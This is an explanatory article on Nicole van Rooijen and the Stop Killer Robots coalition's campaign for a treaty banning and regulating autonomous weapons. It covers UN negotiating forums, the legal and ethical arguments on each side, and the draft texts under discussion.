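# Nicole van Rooijen and the Stop Killer Robots campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

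## Van Rooijen, the coalition and the weapons at issue

Nicole van Rooijen is the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of about 300 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The coalition wants states to ban some of them and regulate the rest. Van Rooijen took up the post in January 2025 and works from Geneva, where diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

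In Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, a short interview that introduced her to the campaign's followers, van Rooijen called for a legally binding instrument and for negotiations "as soon as possible". Such an instrument is a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it, unlike a political declaration or a set of guidelines. She argued mainly on moral grounds, saying that if people lose control of the use of force and let machines make life-or-death decisions, "it's the end of our humanity".

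Van Rooijen came to the campaign from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva-based organisation that works to protect people in armed conflict and promotes international humanitarian law, which limits whom parties to a war may attack and how. She says she worked there for over 15 years, both in the field and in high-level negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, she worked in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan before moving to Geneva, and her last ICRC job was head of protection for the Asia-Pacific region. In Stop Killer Robots' *Introducing our new Executive Director*, she said her field experience had shown her the need for stricter adherence to existing law and for new rules to keep pace with technology, in policing as well as in war.

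The post combines advocacy with a good deal of administration. Stop Killer Robots' *Job Description* (2024) offered a one-year contract, open to extension. The director would be the campaign's "primary spokesperson", raise its money, keep it within budget, draw up its strategy, manage a remote team and finish registering it as a Swiss non-profit. The director reports to a steering committee of member organisations, which makes the final decisions on policy, and must also ensure that members from different regions speak for the campaign. Colleagues deliver many of its statements at UN meetings, so a coalition statement is not necessarily in van Rooijen's words.

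### What makes a weapon autonomous

The campaign's definition is close to the one in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* adds that the weapons apply force on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human input". Someone activates the weapon, its sensors collect data, its software compares the data with a description of its intended targets, and a match triggers the attack. The user approves a type of target, and perhaps an area and a length of time, but does not approve individual strikes. The ICRC therefore warns that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

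With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person at a control station watches the images, picks the target and decides to fire. The coalition, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), drew this contrast at its launch, describing drones as a step towards machines with "full combat autonomy". The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of its spokespeople, said he meant computer-directed weapons that find and attack targets by themselves once launched, not the self-willed robots of the *Terminator* films. The distinction depends on who or what selects the target, so the same aircraft can count as either type, according to its software and how its crew uses it.

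Decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions to people who still decide whether to attack, are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Lavender and Habsora, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza, are examples. They fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves each attack, even if hastily. Van Rooijen wrote in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* that the coalition had widened its work to cover such systems, but that the treaty on autonomous weapons was still its main goal.

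States have not agreed on a definition, as van Rooijen pointed out in the same report. UN documents often use the term "lethal" autonomous weapons systems. The campaign's researchers object to the word "lethal" because they think it limits scrutiny to armed conflict and leaves out other uses, such as policing.

Human Rights Watch notes that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, within tight limits on the type of system, the time and area in which it operates, and its surroundings. The campaign is worried about the loosening of those limits. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots paper for diplomats, names Ukraine as a place where armed forces now deploy autonomous weapons.

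### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law covers these weapons as it covers any other, and the debate turns on three of its rules.

- **Distinction:** parties to a conflict must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
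- **Precautions:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing what is feasible to verify targets, choosing means that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Each of these requires judgment. Whether harm is "excessive" depends on what the attacker expects to gain from a particular attack and on who is nearby at the time. A user who does not know when and where a weapon will strike has less information to judge either.

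### From a dozen activists to 301 organisations

Mary Wareham, the campaign's first coordinator, recalls in *Passing the Baton* that Human Rights Watch, where she worked, invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. Representatives of seven NGOs founded the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, and it went public in London the following April, after a day-long conference of 60 people from 33 NGOs. Several founders had helped win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and Wareham writes that they trusted a method they had already tested. The campaign had no funds or staff at first, and she remembers commentators mocking its name and calling its goal unrealistic.

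In 2013 the campaign wanted a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It now seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons systems, and so accepts that some of them will stay legal under conditions. The campaign's reports from Ukraine also suggest that a ban would no longer be pre-emptive.

Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham* confirms that Wareham coordinated the work until March 2021. The coalition then had 172 member organisations in 62 countries. She explained in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) that the staff then took on more of the leadership, guided by Article 36, a British NGO that specialises in reducing harm from weapons. When Stop Killer Robots (2023) advertised for new steering committee members two years later, Article 36 was still the coordinator and Mines Action Canada the treasurer.

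By the end of 2025 the coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, up from 274 in 71 countries that March. The count is a loose measure of strength, because it gives a small national group the same weight as Avaaz, an online campaigning network with nearly 69 million members. The coalition's website lists a central team of only five staff, including van Rooijen, and a communications consultant. Members do much of the lobbying of governments, and the central team funds some of it. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) records $232,280 in small grants to members between June 2024 and March 2025. Organisers from World BEYOND War used one of these grants to approach members of parliament in Senegal, the Gambia, Togo and Nigeria.

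The steering committee is the governing board. It decides on membership, grants and staffing, and guides policy and strategy. At the end of 2025 nine organisations sat on it:

- Amnesty International
- Article 36
- the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, from Nigeria
- Human Rights Watch
- the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists, lawyers and ethicists
- Mines Action Canada
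- PAX, a Dutch peace organisation
- Protection, based in Egypt and France
- SEHLAC, a Latin American network on human security

The campaign's website lists three more (Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation), probably because they joined later.

### Independence and money

For several years the campaign could not hold its own money, so Mines Action Canada, a co-founder, acted as its legal and fiscal sponsor, receiving funds, employing people and keeping the books on its behalf. Mines Action Canada's *Biennial Report* shows that Stop Killer Robots accounted for $1,834,096 (presumably in Canadian dollars) of the organization's spending in the year to March 2025, nearly three quarters of the total.

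The campaign registered a Swiss association in Geneva in 2023 but left it dormant through 2024, with no funds or staff. The association started operating in August 2025. Van Rooijen oversaw the handover to the association, and the coalition now describes itself as fully autonomous legally, administratively and financially. Mines Action Canada keeps its seat on the steering committee.

Most of the campaign's money comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, an umbrella foundation that manages funds for donors and passes their gifts on to charities. The original donors therefore can't be identified from the foundation's name alone. According to its *Activity report 2024* (2026), the foundation launched a Peace Fund in 2025 that supports Stop Killer Robots, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the Lex International Fund, which works on the law governing weapons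 and armed conflict. Its account of the fund names these recipients but not the donors. The City and the Canton of Geneva also support the campaign, and a private Japanese donor, United Peace International, gave money in 2024. The coalition made widening its donor base its priority for 2025 but still received most of that year's funding from the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation.

The new association's first accounts, which cover only August to December 2025, show income of 1,199,228 Swiss francs, about 60% of it from donations and almost all the rest from grants. Spending was roughly 481,000 francs, leaving a surplus of 734,763 francs after financial income is added. The surplus may be mostly due to when grants arrived. Mines Action Canada's books are a better guide to the campaign's full-year costs, which were the $1.83 million already mentioned and $1,961,894 the year before.

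### Two UN forums, two ways of deciding

The treaty van Rooijen wants could come out of either of two forums. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty. Its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon or problem and binding the states that accept it. Campaigners like to cite the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons as a precedent. The ICRC also wants a new CCW protocol on autonomous weapons.

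Since 2016 a Group of Governmental Experts has done the CCW's detailed work on autonomous weapons. States discuss the weapons in the group and adopt reports by consensus. A Review Conference, held about every five years, then decides what happens next. According to a United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the seventh conference, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented its final report, adopted the week before, and delegations gave their views on it.

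The Review Conference also decides by consensus, so any one of the convention's parties, which numbered 128 in 2026, can block a mandate that all the others support. A state that dislikes a new protocol could decline to join it, but consensus also lets that state stop the others from negotiating one within the CCW. After the sixth Review Conference, in 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

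States can also stall well before a final decision. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, describes delegations that refused to confirm the rules of procedure, blocked observers from taking part or insisted on meeting informally. The CCW has accordingly produced little new law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's remark that it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is fair if one excludes a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which deals mainly with clearing munitions after fighting ends.

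In the UN General Assembly, the other forum, no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. In 2024 a resolution on autonomous weapons won 161 votes in the committee and 166 in the Assembly. The committee adopted the latest one on 29 October 2026 with 163 states in support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*.

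Such a resolution does not oblige even the states that vote for it to give up or restrict a weapon, but it can lead to further work. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. As they ended, Sawaya (2025) interviewed van Rooijen for UN News in *‘Political courage’ urgently needed to address ‘killer robots’*. A majority in the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state stayed away from those talks, and none has joined the treaty.

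## The case for a binding treaty and the objections to it

Van Rooijen set out the case for a treaty at length in a speech at the UN in New York on 12 May 2025. Her task was to summarise the 29 submissions that contributors other than governments had sent after the Secretary-General invited comments on autonomous weapons in 2024. Most of the speech, Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report* (2025), therefore relays other people's views, but she closed by calling for a treaty.

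She presented the main principles as common ground among "diverse stakeholder voices". The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) reproduces the submissions, many of which came from within the campaign. The campaign, its youth network and all nine organisations on its steering committee at the end of 2025 had each written or co-written one. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of support beyond the campaign. The report also contains replies from governments, several of which oppose a treaty.

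### Should a machine decide who dies?

Van Rooijen starts from a moral objection. In an interview on the campaign's website, she said that autonomous weapons cross "such a fundamental ethical line". She took the same position in a 2025 interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, titled *‘Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable’*.

Stop Killer Robots objects to what it calls digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Its *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) argues that an autonomous weapon "senses" a collection of data points rather than seeing a human being. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mary Wareham invoked the Martens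 Clause, a provision of humanitarian law under which the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" protect people where no specific treaty does. She said machines feel no compassion and cannot understand what it means for a person to die.

As Closer To Truth's *Non conscious on conscious violence* explains, people who hold this view would reject autonomous weapons even if the machines identified every target correctly and made war no more likely. The campaign agrees, at least about weapons that target people, which it told the UN in 2024 would be unacceptable even under meaningful human control.

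An obvious objection is that an artillery shell does not recognise its victims as human either, and the crew that fires it may never see them. The campaign can reply that the crew chose where and when to strike, whereas an autonomous weapon's sensors and software determine what it hits, when and where. The principle is harder to defend if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because following it would then mean more civilian deaths. People who care most about the number of deaths will probably reject the principle in that case. Others will hold that some ways of killing are wrong however many lives they save, and testing the weapons could not settle that disagreement.

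Russia told the UN that humanity and public conscience cannot be the sole grounds for restricting a weapon. It also listed operators' "moral, religious or ethical beliefs" among the causes of harmful mistakes, whereas Wareham regards compassion and moral judgment as safeguards.

### The soldier who surrenders

The legal argument for a treaty rests on humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, said in NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that autonomous weapons may not be able to tell these soldiers from those still fighting, because the machines do not understand "contextual signals" as people do.

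Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack enemy soldiers in a stretch of trench over the next hour. Its software looks for people carrying rifles. When the commander activates it, everyone in the trench is a lawful target. Twenty minutes later, one of them surrenders. He might raise his hands, wave a shirt, or walk slowly forward with his rifle slung across his back. The law now protects him, but he still fits the target description, and the commander may not know that anything has changed. A person watching him would have to call off the attack. The drone will do so only if its designers prepared it for this situation and its sensors pick up the right cues, and it must also cope with enemies who fake surrender.

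The United States thinks existing law can handle such cases. It told the UN that nothing in humanitarian law prohibits a weapon that selects and engages targets, and that armed forces have used such weapons for decades "without legal controversy". In its view, combatants must use autonomous functions in good faith, with due diligence and in light of the information they have. On that reading, a commander who expects surrenders should set tighter limits or choose another weapon, and one who ignores the risk breaks existing law.

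Russia sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions. Turkey took a similar position in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment in the expert group's report set no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The delegate spoke hours before the overnight deal on the report, which The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) described.

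The ICRC accepts that existing law limits these weapons, but it argues in its submission to the UN that new rules are needed because states disagree about what the limits are. Existing law also differs from state to state. Turkey, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks, and its delegate would not accept that the report's wording reflected settled custom binding on every state.

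That protocol also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons. Russia pointed out that it does not explain how to carry out the reviews or oblige anyone to publish them, and concluded that a universal review procedure would be "futile". One could equally conclude that outsiders currently have no way to check whether a government has done its reviews.

Haines limited her warning to "the technology we are seeing", so better software may weaken it. The surrender case therefore supports strict limits now more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

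### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that people misjudge, act on emotion and need rest, while machines keep getting better at recognising threats, according to *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’* (Lennon, 2025). Russia told the UN it was "commonly known" that autonomous weapons can make errors less likely. The United States wrote that weapons with "smart" features can strike more accurately, and with less risk to civilians, than weapons without them.

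Neither government gave figures there. The American examples were the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and missiles that find their target after launch. Aegis and Patriot are mostly used against aircraft and missiles, which are much easier to identify than a combatant in a crowded street, so their record is weak evidence about weapons that target people.

The campaign's evidence is thin too. Wareham told Lennon that machines mistake human targets very easily. She said they could mistake a wheelchair for a weapon, and facial recognition can fail on some skin tones. These failures are plausible, and the campaign has good reason to fear that they would most harm groups that already suffer discrimination. But Wareham gave no error rate, and soldiers also misidentify people.

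Settling this dispute would require testing soldiers and machines on the same tasks, in smoke and bad weather, with decoys, civilians and people trying to surrender. Armed forces may have some of this data but have little reason to publish it.

A lower error rate might still lead to more victims. If an army halves the share of its strikes that hit the wrong people but carries out three times as many strikes, it hits the wrong people 50% more often. Critics of AI in targeting worry that it makes strikes faster and more numerous, as well as about individual mistakes.

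Human control does not guarantee restraint either. Lennon reports that Russian-operated drones killed more than 150 civilians in Ukraine's Kherson region, in attacks that a UN-appointed investigation found to be crimes against humanity. An autonomous weapon would not act out of cruelty, but it would carry out a cruel order. Greater accuracy would make this problem worse, because a system good enough to tell friend from foe could also hunt down particular people or groups, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

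### Who answers for an unlawful attack?

"Who is accountable?" van Rooijen asked in her interview with Lennon. "Is it the manufacturer? Or the person who programmed the algorithm?" In her UN speech, she reported civil society groups' submissions that an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot prevent an unlawful attack, and that a court may find it unfair to punish the operator for it. The groups said victims could then be left without justice or reparations.

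The difficulty is that a war crime conviction generally requires proof of what someone intended or knew. In the trench example, the drone has no intentions, the commander did not mean to kill a man who was surrendering, and the programmer may have finished work years earlier. Each contributed to the death, perhaps without committing a crime.

Russia answers that responsibility lies with the official who gives the weapon its task and orders its use. Several other states told the UN that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether a person or a machine applies it. The state can also be liable for an unlawful attack.

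This is a reasonable answer to who *should* be responsible, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what a court would do. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but a machine cannot commit a crime, and a commander may have had no warning of its mistake. The campaign wants to prevent this gap in responsibility by requiring users to understand a weapon well enough to foresee its effects and explain them afterwards. Russia also thinks the responsible official should have the necessary knowledge and skills, but it would let each state decide what form human control takes.

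Objectors could add that courts punish few unlawful attacks even when a person fired the weapon. That is a fair reason not to expect too much of a treaty, but it hardly justifies making prosecution even harder.

### Arms races, proliferation and policing

The case for a treaty also rests on predictions about how these weapons would affect international politics. According to van Rooijen, regional organisations fear that poorer countries would fall further behind militarily or divert money from healthcare and education to keep up. Several states told the UN that governments might go to war more readily if they expected to lose fewer of their own soldiers. These states also worried that opposing machines could react to each other and escalate a fight before anyone intervened.

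There is good evidence of military competition. Wareham lists the United States, Russia, China, Israel and South Korea as heavy investors, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The claim that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war is much harder to test, since nobody can observe which wars a government would have avoided with different weapons. The argument is that governments would go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers were at risk, but this reduced risk is also one of the weapons' main attractions. Governments have a legitimate interest in keeping their soldiers alive, and some listed this among the benefits in their replies to the UN.

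Van Rooijen said in UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025) that autonomous weapons were becoming cheaper to develop, which could put them within reach of armed groups as well as states. NPR gives the example of a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone wearing a red sweater or carrying a poster. A treaty would not bind a terrorist group, but it could reduce the number of factories and arsenals from which such a group might buy or steal weapons. It would do little about weapons that people can assemble from civilian drones and freely available software. One reply to the UN suggested export controls, which might help with components, although there too states warned against undue restrictions on technology.

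Amnesty International argued in its submission that police use force almost entirely against people, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would in effect keep such weapons out of policing. Human rights law also permits force in fewer circumstances than the law of war does. Opponents can answer that existing law already prohibits police abuses, whatever weapon is used. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a new protocol to it might not cover the police.

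### Why not rely on voluntary rules?

Van Rooijen said in her speech that voluntary norms could be "useful interim steps" but "are not enough." The United States has put most effort into the voluntary approach. It has an internal Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. It rejects a single standard of "meaningful human control", arguing that the right amount of human judgment varies by situation and that computers do some tasks better.

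Voluntary rules are quicker to agree on and easier to update than a treaty, but they are also easier to drop. A government can rewrite its own directive without asking anyone, and a rival has no legal grounds to complain if it does. Van Rooijen also reported that some in industry feared market incentives would work against human rights unless regulation was clear and enforceable.

One objection is that a treaty would restrain only those who obey it. In November 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". NPR cites the remark as a sign of growing American doubts about international law in general, but it can easily be applied to this treaty. Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, an American organisation, took a milder position on Fox News, accepting that some regulation was necessary but urging the United States to "proceed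 with caution" on international law. The United States, Russia and Israel all oppose binding rules. If they stay out, a treaty might restrict the countries least likely to abuse the weapons.

Campaigners usually answer by citing the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States never ratified it but, as NPR notes, gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can thus change the behaviour of a state that never joins it, partly by making a weapon disreputable.

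The landmine precedent has limits. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left that treaty because of the threat from Russia, so stigma may fade when governments feel endangered. Cheating on an autonomous weapons treaty would also be hard to detect, as rival governments know. Inspectors can count mines, but a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. Still, most weapons law faces a similar problem, and a binding rule would at least give officers, engineers and courts in member states a clear standard to apply. Whether that is worth the military disadvantage depends on how useful the weapons turn out to be, which outsiders can't yet judge.

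### The wider remit and the "pipeline of harm"

In the 2025 annual report of Stop Killer Robots, van Rooijen announced a wider remit that covers decision-support systems, AI-enabled targeting and "the automation of harm by armed actors". She linked these to autonomous weapons through what the campaign calls the "pipeline of harm". It begins when companies or governments collect personal data without informed consent. They may then misuse the data for control and feed them into algorithms, which can eventually select individuals to attack. Autonomous weapons are the last stage. Van Rooijen does not expect the campaign to become expert in every stage, but she wants people who work on civilian AI or on weapons to stop treating the two subjects as separate. The campaign has also approached investors and, with the investment firm Etica Funds, launched a statement supporting a treaty.

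Recent wars help to explain the change. In Gaza, according to Tech Policy Press, people have spent only seconds checking and approving targets that AI systems proposed. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli air strikes of February to April 2026. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude model reportedly helped support the attacks.

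The US commander, Admiral Cooper, said that such tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes him insisting that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice chair, questioned how closely people were checking. He told AFP, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2026), that both countries had probably used AI to identify targets, given the short planning phase and the large number of targets.

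The best-known case, and the hardest to interpret, is a strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. It killed around 175 people, many of them children, according to Common Dreams, which also noted that the public did not know whether AI had played a part in the deadliest strikes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) attributes the disaster to outdated intelligence and systems that turn intelligence into attacks faster. If that is right, the software need not have made an error itself, but it left people less time to notice that the intelligence was outdated.

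Accounts differ on whether autonomous weapons are being used in Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots lists it among the places where they are in use, and the ICRC calls such weapons "already a reality". But NPR reported in November 2026 that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons there and in Gaza. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, and a journalist can't easily tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a machine chose its target.

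The wider remit strengthens the case for a treaty because a rule that covered only full autonomy would be easy to evade. Palestine warned the UN about "nominal human input", such as pressing a button without considering whether the attack is lawful. If a person has only seconds to review a decision-support system's output, the system may work much like an autonomous weapon. Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, criticises AI companies for drawing their red lines around fully autonomous weapons. She thinks this diverts attention from the tools they are helping to build now. A treaty limited to fully autonomous weapons could also divert attention from those tools.

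But the harm in Gaza and Iran is poor evidence for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign itself told the UN in 2024 that the decision-support systems Israel reportedly used in Gaza were not autonomous weapons. For those systems it proposes a different and more drastic remedy, an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Human Rights Watch joined that call in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026). The campaign also signed a joint statement in June 2026 asking states to stop using AI in military targeting. The signatories dispute that AI is making war more precise or humane, according to the text on Amnesty International USA's website. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports that they also warn that human review may become a formality.

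Those demands go well beyond a treaty that would leave some autonomous weapons legal, and they let opponents argue that the campaign really wants to stop all military AI. The early stages of the "pipeline" are even harder for arms negotiators to regulate, because they fall largely under privacy law. The campaign's central team is also small, which limits how much it can do.

Widening the debate beyond autonomous weapons probably helps when campaigners use it to show that human control must involve more than approving a list of targets, but it blurs the argument when they treat all military AI as one problem. In a 2025 statement for Stop Killer Robots, Yanitra Kumaraguru told the First Committee that decision-support systems had contributed to harm in current conflicts, then called for rules to stop a "slide towards machines making life-and-death decisions". The campaign's August 2026 briefing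 for diplomats was more careful, citing Gaza and Iran only as examples of military AI "more broadly".

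## What the treaty would ban and require

Stop Killer Robots wants a mix of bans and regulation, which diplomats call a "two-tier approach". The Red Cross proposes the same structure, and governments in Geneva have drafted a similar text. The three versions differ mainly in which weapons they would ban.

### Two bans and a set of duties

One of the campaign's bans would cover weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control anywhere. Such control means that people must understand, limit and answer for each use of force. If a crew could control a weapon adequately over the open sea but not over a city, the weapon would stay legal, but the regulations would prohibit its use over the city.

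In Stop Killer Robots' March 2026 statement *Box IV*, Lauren Barnard said that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, because these always respond to the same input in the same way. Armed forces could not reliably test more complex systems this way, and the campaign believes that many of those systems could never be under meaningful human control.

The ban would clearly cover a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because its behaviour may come to differ from what its testers saw. It is less clear whether the ban would cover weapons that rely on image-recognition software. Such software may be fully deterministic once its training ends, yet nobody can work out in advance how it will respond to every scene it might encounter. The ban could cover most of these weapons or very few, depending on how strictly it is read.

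The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those that armies or police design or use to target people, no matter how closely the user controlled them. Besides the campaign's moral reasons, Barnard gave the practical reason that developers can reduce bias in an algorithm but can't eliminate it. This ban would be easier to apply than the first because it depends on what the weapon targets rather than on how much control is enough.

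All other autonomous weapons would be legal under certain conditions. Users would have to limit the types of target, the area and length of time in which the weapon operates, and the number of attacks. These limits matter because more can change before a weapon strikes if it operates for longer or travels further. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), Jennifer Menninger urged states to keep every part of their draft that helped ensure meaningful human control. She also said users need a "functional understanding" of their weapons. That presumably means knowing what the sensors respond to, what triggers an attack and when the software tends to fail, but not how to read its code.

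### Where the Red Cross differs

The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would ban "unpredictable" autonomous weapons as well, and limit the targets, area, duration, situations and scale of use for all the rest. It says it does not want to ban every autonomous weapon.

The ICRC's first ban therefore depends on whether a weapon is predictable, while the campaign's depends on whether people can control it. Both would cover an unpredictable weapon. They could differ over a swarm that behaves exactly as its designers intended but attacks too quickly for its operator to follow or stop. The campaign could argue that nobody can meaningfully control such a swarm, while the ICRC's paper would more naturally lead to strict limits on its use rather than a ban. The campaign's ban is probably a little wider, though the ICRC's list of unacceptable weapons is open-ended.

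The ICRC and the campaign also justify human control somewhat differently. The ICRC bases its bans on an "unacceptable risk" of violating humanitarian law. In its August 2026 briefing, the campaign complained that talks focused on legal compliance could downplay the broader importance of human control. If software improved enough to follow the law reliably, the case for a ban based on legal risk would weaken somewhat, while the campaign's case would not. The difference is one of emphasis, because the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting machines make life-and-death decisions.

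### A missile defence system and a hunting drone

The campaign's rules would probably allow a warship to use a gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar, even if the gun is an autonomous weapon. In automatic mode, it picks its targets and fires by itself, because a fast missile may leave the crew less than a minute to react. It targets missiles and covers a small area around the ship, and the crew know what triggers it and can switch it off. In a busy strait with airliners overhead, the rules might still require the crew to narrow the target description or go back to approving each shot. The ICRC's rules would lead to the same result, and its limit on "situations" deals with the strait most directly.

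Both organisations would ban a drone that searches a valley for four hours and attacks anyone whose shape and heat signature match those of a person carrying a rifle. Because the drone targets people, they would ban it even with better software, a smaller search area or a commander who could recall it.

If the army reprogrammed the drone to attack only tanks, it would move into the regulated tier. The commander would have to limit the search and know how reliably the software distinguishes tanks from tractors. A tank usually has people inside, and the drone would kill them too. The ICRC's phrase "target humans directly" and the campaign's focus on what the weapon targets both seem to leave this legal. Critics could reasonably ask why a machine may kill a soldier in a tank but not one standing next to it. The best answer is probably the practical one that a tank is a military object whatever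 its crew are doing, whereas a person's status can depend on whether he is fighting, wounded or surrendering.

### The rolling text and the September report

Governments worked from a "rolling text", which the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. The group adopted its final report on the night of 4–5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

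| | The campaign's demands | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Broad, without the word "lethal" | Systems that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator's intervention | Similar, based on what a system "is capable of" |
| **Weapons beyond human control** | Ban | Ban on use if the weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law, or if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as that law requires | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
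| **Anti-personnel weapons** | Ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| **Human role** | Meaningful human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| **Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability** | Include all four | None of the four terms | None of the four terms |
| **Ethics** | Address ethical concerns fully | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
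| **Relevant law** | Include human rights concerns | International law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Law applicable in armed conflict |
| **Design and development** | Make safeguards binding throughout a weapon's life | States must take the rules into account | No reference |

The December text had the two-tier structure, but its bans added little to existing law. Human Rights Watch asked for two more specific bans, on weapons that target people and on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It acknowledged that the text required human judgement and control, but the text did not make clear that a weapon without them would be illegal.

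The December text's closest provision to an anti-personnel ban advised states to confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects". A state that followed this advice would not send the hunting drone. But the clause used the word "should", and its stated purpose was to protect civilians, not soldiers. Under either text, an army could argue that the drone was legal if its commander could use it in line with humanitarian law.

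### Disputes over the definition

The campaign wanted a broad definition, so that negotiators could decide later which weapons to ban and which to regulate. In Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), Elizabeth Minor argued for dropping the word "lethal" because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic. A drone that blinds people or destroys a radar might select its targets in the same way as one that kills. The December text kept the word but made clear that the definition could cover systems that only injured people or damaged objects. That removed most of the practical problem, although Le Poidevin reported that diplomats were still debating "lethality" on the last day of the September session.

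The word "identify" could matter more. Human Rights Watch worried that states might use it to narrow the definition. A simple weapon that fires at any source of heat selects and attacks a target, but its owner could claim that it never identifies one. The ICRC's definition avoids this by leaving the word out. The chair still used all three verbs (identify, select and engage) when he explained the definition on 4 September.

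The chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but did not adopt them. A navy therefore could not exclude its missile defence system from the definition by calling it defensive. Read literally, the definition would also cover a drone with an autonomous mode, even when a pilot was flying it.

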